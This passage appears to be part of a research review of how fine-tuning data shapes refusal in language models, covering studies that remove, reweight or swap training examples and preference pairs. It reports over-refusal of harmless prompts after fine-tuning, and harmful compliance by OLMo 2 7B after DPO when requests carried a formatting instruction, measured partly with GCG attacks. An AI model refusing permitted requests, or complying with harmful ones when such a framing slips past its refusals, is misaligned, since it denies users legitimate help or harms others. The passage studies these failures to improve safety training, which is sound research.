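Habibi and colleagues tried removal on a much smaller scale, with the 100 refusals and 100 harmless answers they had used to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They built a linear model that predicts the log probability of "I can't" from 75 features of the language model's activations. Each feature roughly matches a theme, such as violent scenes or religious groups. They then took one training step on each example and estimated how that step would change the linear model's coefficients.

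This can reveal examples whose main effect is on the wrong theme. For instance, a refusal of a question about penis size mostly strengthened the link between refusal and ordinary requests for information. The researchers removed such examples in two ways, with an automatic rule and with human review of the flagged examples. They retrained and repeated their test on 100 prompts of each kind. The counts of harmless refusals are again estimates from precision figures:

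| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 |

Removing the examples reduced refusals of harmful prompts only from 97 to 96, so they had almost no value when judged by refusal utility alone. They appear to have affected over-refusal instead.

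The automatic rule made little difference, which is unsurprising because the linear model predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, and always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. Human review did better, but a difference of ten prompts with a single seed is weak evidence. Habibi and colleagues also had no random-removal control, and the prompts they used for selection overlapped with the test prompts. Removal also changed the balance between refusals and harmless answers in the training data, which could reduce over-refusal no matter which refusals they removed.

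### Removing and swapping preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a larger success with a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused the same requests before.

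The researchers averaged the change in activations between the earlier refusals and the later harmful replies. They then looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected replies differed in the same direction. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused it.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs, or about 8%, reduced the rate of harmful replies by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by a judge model, by a gradient method or at random. However, the judge and the gradient method did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Filtering did not worsen the XSTest score, so over-refusal does not explain the improvement.

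Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in the same pairs reduced harmful replies by 78%. This is close to giving each pair a weight of −1, because at the start of DPO a swapped pair's gradient is the negative of the original's. Reweighting therefore changed behavior in the predicted direction, though the reduction was much less than twice that from removing the pairs. Twenty language models had written the training replies, and removing all the data from the four worst reduced harmful replies by 84%. Selecting whole sources can thus work at least as well as scoring individual examples.

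### Why the results differ

The studies changed different amounts of data and used different targets:

| Study | Data removed or changed | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 20% of 939,000 | 43,469 unsafe replies | ASR under two attacks |
| *From Reweighting to Rewriting* | 2.5% of 64,000 | 300 refusals | Safe replies to harmful requests |
| Rosser and Lee | 10% or 25% of 25,000 | Examples or descriptions of the behavior | Judge's score on 100 questions |
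| Habibi and colleagues | Flagged examples among 200 | Features linked to refusal | Refusals on 200 prompts |
| Goodfire | 8% of 378,000 pairs | Refusals that became harmful replies | Harmful replies to 120 prompts |

The share of data removed could explain most of the conflict between the first two studies. When Reddy and colleagues removed 5% of Tulu 3, the small Llama's ASR fell by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. At half that share, even a real benefit would be hard to detect. Rewriting 2.5% of the examples had large effects, but rewriting added 1,600 new responses of one kind, while removal only took away responses that other examples could partly replace.

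Noise makes the comparison harder. Reddy and colleagues averaged results over three seeds, while *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports its refusal results without error estimates. Its experiments used a fixed data order, which reduces noise but leaves open whether another order would give the same result.

The measure of refusal may matter too. With the full dataset, GCG succeeded on nearly half of the requests for two of the small models, so those models were probably close to switching between refusing and complying on many requests. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the model already handled 84% of HarmBench safely, which is an attack success rate (ASR) of 16%. If refusal follows a logistic curve, the same small shift along it would change about twice as many replies at an ASR of 48% as at 16%.

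The scoring method is another possible cause, since EK-FAC did poorly in both studies that used it. But EK-FAC usually predicts the effects of retraining better than plain gradient similarity, so it would be surprising if the curvature correction itself were the cause. The target set is an equally plausible cause, because SimpleLoRIF scored examples by their resemblance to unsafe replies, while the influence scores estimated how much each example made refusals less likely.

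A judge model was among the best methods for Rosser and Lee but did almost nothing for Reddy and colleagues at the same scale of removal, probably because the two teams wanted to remove different kinds of examples. Examples that teach refusal usually contain a refusal, so a judge can recognize them by reading, but many examples that weaken refusal look like ordinary math or code. A judge can also recognize harmful preference pairs, because the accepted reply openly complies.

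One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could score one dataset with both SimpleLoRIF and EK-FAC, using the same target set, then fine-tune models after removing 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the examples, chosen by each score or at random. With three seeds per condition, including the full dataset, this would take 39 fine-tuning runs. Testing every model on both direct requests and GCG attacks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the way refusal is measured.
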